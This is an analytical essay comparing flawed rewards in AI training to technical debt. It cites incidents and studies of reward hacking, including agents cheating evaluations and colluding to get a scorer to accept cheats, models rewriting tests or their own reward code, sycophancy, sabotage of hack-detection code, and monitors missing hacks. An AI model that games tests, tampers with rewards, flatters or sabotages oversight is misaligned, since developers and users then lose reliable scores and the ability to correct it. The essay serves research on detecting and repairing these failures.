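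METR, an organization that tests AI models, published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* in June 2025. A year later, its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recorded the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In a broader progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. These agents were trying to succeed at their tasks or look as if they had, which need not involve any desire for reward.

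The clearest case of agents targeting their scorer comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the results of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on the cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. They then spent several days working together to get the scorer to accept cheats.

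An evaluation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the agents probably made this progress by reasoning and experimenting, without further reinforcement. Earlier training may have made them inclined to do so, but the incident can't establish that. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploits that training reinforces from cheating on an assigned task. The two often occur together, but they can occur separately and call for different remedies.

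### Which evidence supports which kind of search

| Evidence | Kind of search it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that spread during training, as in Li and colleagues' experiments | Sampling and reinforcement | Whether the model represents its reward |
| Changes in behaviour after Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about the grader | A tendency to pursue the grader's approval | Whether the model values approval for its own sake |
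| Transcripts and incidents in which models work on how to satisfy or fool a scorer | Reasoning about the grader during a task | Whether reinforcement produced the behaviour |

If a model tended to pursue reward, the sampling limit would offer much less protection. The grader's taste for single quotation marks was fictional, so the o3 run had presumably never rewarded it, yet checkpoints often followed such preferences after learning of them from documents. A model that learns about a flaw in its reward might likewise exploit it on the first attempt, even if an ordinary policy would need 693,000 samples for a 50% chance of finding it. Training could then reinforce the exploit.

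## Can developers see the cost building up?

The engineers who brought the term "debt" into machine learning were mostly writing about hidden costs, so hidden costs alone don't make it the wrong word for a flawed reward. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers in its data. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, a code change stops the old numbers from reaching the database, and the model loses an input it needs.

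Undeclared consumers are hidden in the same way, and Sculley and colleagues note that ordinary software engineering already called this problem visibility debt. Compilers can list code dependencies, but few comparable tools exist for data. Sculley and colleagues also caution that a team that still moves quickly doesn't necessarily have little debt, since the debt's full effects become apparent only over time.

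### Debts that nobody chose

Developers can also take on technical debt without knowing it. Some programmers, including Robert Martin, wanted to reserve the term for deliberate trade-offs and argued that a mess is not a debt. Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, replied that a metaphor should be judged by whether it helps people think about design problems. He classified debts as deliberate or inadvertent, and as prudent or reckless. Flaws in rewards can fall into all four of these categories, as the invented examples below show.

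| | Deliberate | Inadvertent |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent | A team uses a crude length penalty to meet a release date, after weighing the cost of replacing it | A careful team learns from a training run what its reward should have measured |
| Reckless | A team knows that a model can cheat its tests but trains on them anyway to save time | A team adds up its rewards without knowing that a model could exploit the sum |

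Fowler thinks even excellent teams inevitably take on prudent, inadvertent debt, because programmers learn as they program and may need a year to understand what the best design would have been. He can't think of a financial equivalent for this kind of debt. The metaphor therefore differed from ordinary borrowing long before anyone applied it to rewards, and a developer surprised by a flawed reward can still be in debt in Fowler's sense.

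### What a rising score can hide

The two cases still differ in what developers see once the flaw starts to do harm. When the old product numbers disappear, the model's predictions get worse, and anyone who compares them with actual sales can see it. Sculley and colleagues recommend a simple check called prediction bias, which compares how often a model predicts each outcome with how often it occurs. For example, if a filter marks 20 per cent of messages as spam but users now report that 35 per cent are spam, something has changed. A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average would pass this check, but Sculley and colleagues found it surprisingly useful.

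Developers get no such warning when a policy exploits its reward, because the exploit raises the score. In the earlier example, where good answers earn 1 and worthless exploits earn 2, the average reward is the share of good answers, which is the real quality, plus the extra reward from exploits.

| KL penalty β | Average reward | Real quality | Reward from exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
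| 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 1/6 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

A developer who sees only the second column would prefer the last policy. Testing it on new prompts wouldn't help if the same reward scored the answers, because the policy would use the same exploits on them. Developers can use new prompts to detect that a model has memorized its training problems, but they need a different way of scoring to detect an exploit.

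A flaw in a prediction model can make its test score too high, as when an X-ray classifier learned to recognize which hospital an image came from. The excess is usually fairly steady, whereas under policy optimization the part of the score that comes from the flaw can grow throughout training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a broad set of checks in place when it released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

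One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

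Adding reward signals together can produce a result like this. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.15 higher. With either new signal alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.05. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. If the model starts out giving the two answers equally often and the KL penalty is β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer about 8 per cent of the time with either new signal and over 99 per cent of the time with both. A team that tested the signals one at a time would miss the problem. OpenAI's changes also included memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals, so they must have combined in a more complicated way.

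Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the company's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy either, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

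The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, 28 April, it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

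The A/B tests were a weak check partly because they measured some of what the reward measured. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would probably do well. The tests also used side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI doesn't say which measure most influenced its decision to release the update. It later concluded that the tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

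OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It does not report an experiment that isolates the interaction between the changes. Testing every combination of three changes would require training and evaluating eight models, and ten changes would require 1,024. Without such a test, one can't rule out that the thumbs signal would have caused most of the flattery by itself, and that the separate tests missed it because nobody was measuring flattery.

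The case still fits the debt metaphor in one respect, because the testers' unease was what Sculley and colleagues call a "smell", a subjective sign that a system may have an underlying problem. OpenAI has since said it will let such impressions block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

### Reward code that read the wrong text

A training pipeline can also reward something its developers did not intend. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed such a fault in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic generally does not let the reward depend on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the reward code access to this reasoning. The affected tasks were graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected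 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The reward code was, in effect, an undeclared consumer of the reasoning text. The fault was ordinary visibility debt, but policy optimization could change the model's reasoning because of it, by making any reasoning that the code happened to score well more likely. Rewarding reasoning text can also teach a model to leave out its exploits, which monitors would otherwise find there. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

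Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, smaller error of the same kind near the end of training Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes later estimates from a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. They put the share of affected episodes used in training at 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview, 2.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent for three versions of Opus. Anthropic added that it had previously believed almost all such leaks were gone, but then found more.

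Here the usual remedies for debt would help. Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions against undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its owners knowing, and a team could apply such restrictions to reward code. The team could also replace the reasoning in a few finished episodes with random text, leave the answers unchanged and run the reward again. If a score changes by more than the scorer's normal variation, the code is reading the reasoning, which it shouldn't. Tests like this would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, because the thumbs signal used the ratings OpenAI intended it to use.

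### How well held-out tests work

For programming tasks, developers can keep some tests out of training and compare the results. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for coding agents that build software over many steps. The visible tests check individual features, and the hidden ones check whether the features work together. For a database, for instance, the visible tests cover the commands for selecting, joining and grouping data separately, while a hidden test can require all three in one query. The benchmark defines the reward hacking gap as

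gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

An agent that passed 95 per cent of the visible tests and 60 per cent of the hidden ones would have a gap of 35 percentage points. *SpecBench* found that the gap grew with task complexity, so the visible score was least reliable on the larger projects. Some of the gap may come from honest mistakes, because making features work together is harder than making each work alone. Developers would want to know about those mistakes too, but they can't tell from the gap how much of it comes from cheating.

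Hidden tests can also miss an exploit. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4 passed both the visible and the hidden tests in three cases without writing a fully general solution. The test cases for that problem were so poorly distributed that a rough shortcut passed both sets. Hidden tests drawn from the same source as the visible ones are likely to miss the same exploits. The benchmark also recorded reward hacking by agents that failed the visible tests, so a low score doesn't rule it out.

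Even when developers see a large drop on a held-out test, they may not know what caused it. *RLAR* (2026) reports that three models trained on different learned rewards all scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their arithmetic may have been fine, but they used the answer format of another benchmark, while the instructions required four hash signs before the final answer. The researchers discovered this by reading the outputs.

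Averages can also hide exploits. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct, and the reward accepts 40 of these along with 10 wrong ones. The average reward and the true accuracy are both 50 per cent, so the gap between them is zero, although a fifth of the rewarded answers are wrong. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that work with images and text, sensibly reports a reward hacking rate and a rate of newly rewarded failures alongside the gap between the reward and an oracle.

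### What a log of each component shows

Recording each reward component separately takes little extra work, and it can show one component improving while another gets worse, which the total conceals. In Li and colleagues' programming experiments, the smaller model's programs were faster after training but less often correct. If the same happened on the training problems, a log of the correctness component would have revealed the exploit.

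A log would have been less useful in their mathematics experiments, because the 4-billion-parameter model that learned to guess had improved on both correctness and brevity. The harm appeared only in comparison with the model trained on correctness alone. To detect such harm, a developer would also need to train a model on correctness alone, at least for a short run.

Separate averages also don't show which successes occur together. The two invented policies below would produce identical logs, with 50% of answers correct and 50% of answers short.

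| | Correct and short | Correct and long | Wrong and short | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Policy B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Policy A never gives a short answer that is wrong, but half of policy B's answers are short guesses. Recording how often each combination of length and correctness occurs would distinguish the two policies and take almost no extra work. Sculley and colleagues recommend calculating metrics for separate slices of the data. Prompt difficulty is a natural way to divide it here, because guessing increases reward the most on problems that the model can't solve.

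None of this helps if every logged measure improves while accuracy falls, as happened with Verma's search agent.

### Comparing rewarded with unrewarded outputs

Developers can also investigate what the reward favours by sorting many responses to the same prompts by reward and looking for features that are more common near the top. Suppose 30 per cent of the highest-scoring answers compliment the user and only 10 per cent of the lowest-scoring ones do. The reward may favour compliments, or better answers may happen to contain more of them. To tell which, developers can remove the compliments, leave the rest of each answer unchanged and score it again. If the scores fall, the compliments were raising the reward.

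Sorting responses by score lets people find an exploit with much less reading. If an exploit makes up 0.1 per cent of responses, reading 300 at random gives only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing it. But 10,000 responses would contain about ten exploits, and if the exploit outscores everything else, those would be at the top of the sorted list. As training amplifies an exploit, it becomes harder to detect from the training score but easier to find in the outputs, for anyone who reads them and can recognize it. Twenty random responses have a 2 per cent chance of including an exploit at its original rate, but are almost certain to include one once it accounts for half of all responses.

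The hard part is recognising a reward hack, for automated monitors as well as for people. Anthropic tested a key part of its training-monitoring system against a set of realistic reward hacks. It caught about 90 per cent of them often enough that it would have raised a severe alarm. The hacks it did not reliably detect included cases in which a model did only the graded part of a task, and one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. These are harder to spot than a rewritten test file because they look like ordinary work. The 90 per cent figure comes from hacks that Anthropic already knew about, so the detection rate for unfamiliar ones could be lower.

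### Keeping a measure independent

A measure loses its independence if developers train on it, and it can lose some even if they only use it to choose between models. If a team keeps adjusting its rewards until the model passes a sycophancy test, the model may only have become good at that test. Anthropic tries to prevent this by separating its data into three parts. Its monitoring and audits are the final test, and it says it never trains directly on them. When the monitoring or audits reveal a problem, its researchers build a small evaluation that reproduces the problem and use it to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Anthropic acknowledges that what its monitors find still influences training indirectly.

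Actual use can reveal problems that developers never thought to test for. The most concerning behaviour that Anthropic saw in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared when its own staff used the model, not in its evaluations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI in which a reasoning model examines how users respond, to detect and diagnose failures that laboratory tests missed. Users then encounter the failure before the developers do, as they did with GPT-4o. If the developers later turn those reactions into a reward, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings, they will need another way to check whether the reactions can be trusted.

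## Can the cost be repaid later?

Programmers usually repay technical debt by refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Once Fowler's team has cleaned up its module, the extra work stops because the clean module replaces the muddled one in the running program.

Correcting a reward does not change the weights of a model already trained on the old one. Further training can change them, but how much of the old behaviour it removes depends on how the corrected reward scores that behaviour and on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference.

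Suppose a flawed reward has raised an exploit from 0.1 to 95.7 per cent of responses, as a gap of 10β would. The developers correct the reward and train to the new optimum. The exponential formula gives the exploit's final share:

| How the corrected reward scores the exploit | Original model as reference | Exploiting policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other responses | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| 5β lower | 0.0007% | 12.9% |
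| 10β lower | under 0.00001% | 0.1% |

The middle column supports the debt metaphor. Its optimum depends only on the original model and the current reward, so the earlier mistake does not affect it, although training may take a long time to reach it. The last column applies to developers who have reset the reference to their current policy. If they merely stop rewarding the exploit, it stays at 95.7 per cent, because nothing reduces it. To get back to 0.1 per cent, they must penalize the exploit as strongly as they once rewarded it.

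### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that outlasted the reward behind it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

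The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful. This personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as elsewhere. The instructions explained part of this. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

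Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same relative proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without those instructions. It also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were legitimate.

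In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to avoid mentioning creatures.

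| Step | Debt term that fits | Does the step need reward amplification? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained on a style reward without knowing that it favoured creatures | Inadvertent debt | No |
| Creature words became more common during reinforcement learning | None | Yes |
| The habit appeared without the Nerdy instructions | Entanglement | Partly, since training had to strengthen the habit before it could spread |
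| Fine-tuning data included the model's own outputs | Direct feedback loop | Partly, since copying alone would not explain why the outputs had so many goblins |
| GPT-5.5 began training before anyone knew the cause | A flaw passed on to a later system | No |
| Staff investigated, filtered data and added an instruction | Interest | No |

The debt analogy fits most of the story well, including the late discovery and the extra work, but it doesn't account for the increase in the model's preference for goblins. If a prediction model had started with a slight preference for goblins, that preference would have stayed about the same.

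OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from reinforcement and how much from fine-tuning. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent in 200 steps. In a second run, a language model periodically looked for such habits and wrote penalties for them. "Okay" spread as before until a penalty covered it, and then declined. Another model, which they trained to write fiction, came to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

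### Four ways to undo a trained behaviour

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier model | The model that people use | The flawed reward, and any outputs that other models have learned from |
| Correct the reward and retrain from an earlier checkpoint | The reward and the weights | Any remaining flaws in the reward |
| Train the behaviour away | The current weights | Possibly the ability to repeat the behaviour |
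| Add an instruction to the prompt | The text the model receives | The weights |

Rolling back can be quick. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in about 24 hours, faster than most teams could refactor a bad module. But rolling back works only if the developers have a good earlier version, and they lose whatever else the update improved. OpenAI's models had been mentioning goblins more and more since at least GPT-5.1, so returning to a version without the problem would have meant giving up several generations of progress.

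Retraining preserves more performance but takes much more compute, and it works only if the corrected reward is good enough to train a new policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in all three. But in the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. They advise developers to use the same number of steps for both.

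The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the one in Codex, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. Adding such an instruction is itself a typical shortcut, because somebody will later have to find out why it is there and whether a newer model still needs it.

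Patches to rules can also miss the mechanism they target. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) let models search for loopholes in simulated social rules and added constraints to close the ones they found. In five environments where training was extended from 10 to 100 rounds, the best scores came early but the number of loopholes kept growing. In the drug patent and credit card environments, later outputs satisfied the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying exploit.

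### Does further training remove a behaviour or hide it?

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this question in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with political flattery. They then tested it on a task outside this training, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the training never did so in 100,000. Retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

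Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used coding environments from the company's own training. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible exploits, through invented documents or prompts, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. More varied safety training was effective.

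Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured how quickly cheating returns after a correction. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that it could fool in three ways. An output counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests and at most about 0.1 on the complete ones. At step 180, when about 40 per cent of outputs were hacks, they copied the model several times and continued training each copy with a different reward.

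With the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent. After 80 steps, the researchers switched back to the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, whereas the original model had taken 164. The researchers also trained other copies on tests with two of the three holes closed, and hacking shifted to the remaining hole, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all hacks.

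The correction also left the model's understanding of the exploits intact. The researchers gave it a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model fully explained the exploit in about 74 per cent of them before the correction and 73 per cent afterwards. A correct reward does not train a model to forget how cheating works, and that knowledge could help it review other people's code.

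The fast return may not depend on this knowledge, though. The corrected model still cheated 3 per cent of the time, far more often than an untrained model would. For the hacking rate to rise from 3 to 25 per cent, the odds of a hack must grow about 11-fold. Starting from one in 100,000, they must grow about 33,000-fold. The remaining 3 per cent could therefore explain much of the faster return. Either way, a team that fixed its reward and later reintroduced a similar flaw would have far less time to notice it.

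Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for behaviour that standard tests miss. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then almost never gave a misaligned answer to the usual questions. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41 per cent, when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data.

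The rate with the cue is still very low. GPT-4o models trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with the same cue, and under 0.4 per cent without it. So training the behaviour away afterwards seems to have removed most of it, while diluting the bad data mainly hid it. All of these models learned from fixed examples, so the results may not carry over to behaviour produced by reinforcement learning.

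Developers can also try to limit the damage in advance with inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that the cheating is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models trained this way scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Dubiński and colleagues found a weakness here too, in an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction to do so. Given the same instruction later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time, even though it had trained on its own outputs, as it would in reinforcement learning.

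Cheating sometimes subsides without correction. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests for their own programs. Both tried to cheat this way from the start, but for about ten steps they mostly wrote new tests that their programs also failed. They then went back to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, when they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the cheating had stopped for good. On easier problems, one model earned enough reward honestly and never returned to cheating.

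### Evidence that repair can work

Automated researchers have had considerable success with problems that developers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems devised training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving general ability. They also worked on a benchmark that the systems had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

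If such methods become routine, removing a known failure could take less work than many refactoring jobs. The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important limit, because the systems had a public benchmark to work towards for each failure. OpenAI had no benchmark for goblins, and spent months finding out what it needed to fix. The tests with larger models and new conversations are good evidence that the repairs generalize, but they don't rule out a small remaining failure that appears under particular cues, like the one Dubiński and colleagues found.

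Baldo and colleagues' penalties are more like regular payments on a debt than full repayment. The system soon dropped penalties for rare habits because they became unnecessary, but the most common habits survived at low rates, so their penalties had to stay and the list of penalties tended to grow. The method also can't act on a habit until it has appeared in the model's outputs. With the penalties, the counselling model scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 for the model trained on the reward alone. For fiction, the scores were 60.5 and 54.8.

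### Why a corrected reward may still have exploits

The same researchers tried to remove the cause by retraining the reward model. They supplemented the original 30,000 or so comparisons with about 15,000 pairs of responses in which the better one showed none of the known habits and the worse one showed at least one. Then they trained a new policy on the corrected reward. Its score on the outside benchmark again rose and then fell, because of habits that were mostly different from the earlier ones. The correction barely changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, which rose from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent.

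A theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, helps explain why such corrections are rarely complete. They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better under the true reward. A proxy is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and equivalent to the true reward if it puts all policies in the same order. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region where any sufficiently small change to a policy's probabilities gives another policy in the region. On such a set, if the true reward is non-trivial, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

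A policy's value is an average over its responses, so a proxy has to rank mixtures of responses correctly as well as single responses. Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 2 |
| Always C | 3 | 3 |
| A and C half the time each | 1.5 | 1.5 |

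The proxy ranks the three answers correctly, but it scores always giving B above the mixture of A and C, even though the mixture has a higher true reward. A proxy for these answers ranks every mixture correctly only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward, such as 0, 2 and 6. The same problem arises among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because the set of these policies also contains an open set.

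Finite sets of policies are different. If the model had to pick one answer and always give it, the proxy above would never reverse a ranking. A cruder proxy that gave B and C the same score would also be unhackable, because it would miss the difference between them without reversing it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A reward for cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable, because cleaning one room never earns more than cleaning two. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms.

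*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in an earlier proof that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that behave differently. The result holds only if the policies vary in more than one direction. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes between them ranks them either correctly or backwards.

A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem shows that a reversed pair of policies exists, but training may never find it, and the loss in true value might be tiny. The definition also includes cases where an excellent policy scores badly on the proxy, which are much less worrying because training is unlikely to find such policies. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". The theorem may not apply to language models either, because the possible responses far outnumber a model's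 weights, so the set of policies the model can represent may not contain an open set.

The theorem means that a reward can remain unsafe to optimize without limit even after a team removes a particular exploit. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the policies or the amount of optimization, and testing a policy before anyone relies on it. Software never becomes free of faults either, but cleaning up one module doesn't start a search for faults in the others.

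### Is harmful behaviour a debt or a defect?

Some software engineers would say that a flattering or cheating model was never an example of technical debt. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) reports a definition that researchers and practitioners agreed on at a seminar at Dagstuhl in April 2016. Technical debt usually means shortcuts that make later changes costlier, and this definition adds that it is "an actual or contingent liability whose impact is limited to internal system qualities", mainly how easily people can maintain and develop the system.

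By this definition, the goblins in users' answers were a defect, because users could see them. The debt was the contaminated fine-tuning data and the poorly understood reward, which made the next model harder to get right. Calling both problems "debt" tends to obscure this difference. Developers can pay off the debt by cleaning the data and redesigning the reward, but that does nothing for people who have already acted on a flattering answer.

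The term "contingent liability" also covers sudden, unpredictable costs, which addresses the complaint that "debt" implies gradual, predictable ones. In accounting, it means an obligation that falls due only if a particular event happens, such as a loan guarantee, which the guarantor pays only if the borrower defaults. Software debt can work the same way. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

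The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in a 2013 order. Knight had stopped using an order-handling function in 2003 but left it in its software. In 2012, new code reused the flag that had once switched the function on, and a technician failed to install that code on one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the old function ran on that server and sent out a large number of orders. In response, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too.

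Knight Capital's dead code had been harmless for nine years, and deleting it would have taken little work. Then the losses came all at once, and the attempt to undo the change that triggered them added to the damage. Ordinary technical debt can therefore cause sudden, irreversible losses, just as reward flaws can. The two differ in how they are triggered. Knight's dead code needed an unlucky combination of human mistakes, whereas policy optimization tries thousands of outputs and reinforces any that trigger the flaw.

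## Which other comparisons fit better, and which debt practices still help?

Some programmers wanted a better comparison than debt even before Knight Capital's sudden losses. Freeman (2010) presents one, which he credits to Chris Matts, in *Bad code isn’t Technical Debt, it’s an unhedged Call Option*. Managers often see debt as a normal and even desirable tool, so the word doesn't alarm them. The word also suggests a predictable cost, but the cost of bad code is unpredictable.

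### Bad code as an option somebody has sold

A call option gives its buyer the right to purchase something later at a price fixed now. In Freeman's example, a supplier takes a payment and agrees to sell 10,000 chocolate Santas at 56 pence each, at any time up to 10 December. If the market price stays low, the supplier simply keeps the payment. If it rises to 72 pence, a supplier with no stock has to buy at 72 and sell at 56, and loses £1,600. At £1, the loss would be £4,400. The option is "unhedged" because the supplier has neither the Santas nor a deal to get them cheaply, so nothing limits the loss.

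A programmer who adds a feature without cleaning up the code gets the benefit at once, just as the supplier gets its payment. If nobody touches the code again, cleaning it up would have been wasted effort. But if a big new client needs the program on another platform, all the quick fixes create a lot of work at the same time. In a later interview, InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014), Freeman described a code base as a portfolio of such options, most of which cost little when called in.

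Freeman's option comparison fits a flawed reward. The team saves some design work now and will probably lose nothing, but its possible losses have no upper limit. One reader objected to Freeman that options expire, unlike unpaid debts. For rewards, though, the expiry date improves the fit, because training can't amplify a flaw after the run ends. A longer run is like a later expiry date, since it gives the policy more chances to sample a rare exploit.

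The option comparison fails because policy optimization both finds the flaw in the reward and makes it more harmful, whereas chocolate prices rise for reasons unrelated to the supplier's promise. The supplier also knows when the buyer exercises the option, because the buyer asks for the Santas, but developers see a better score when a policy exploits the flaw.

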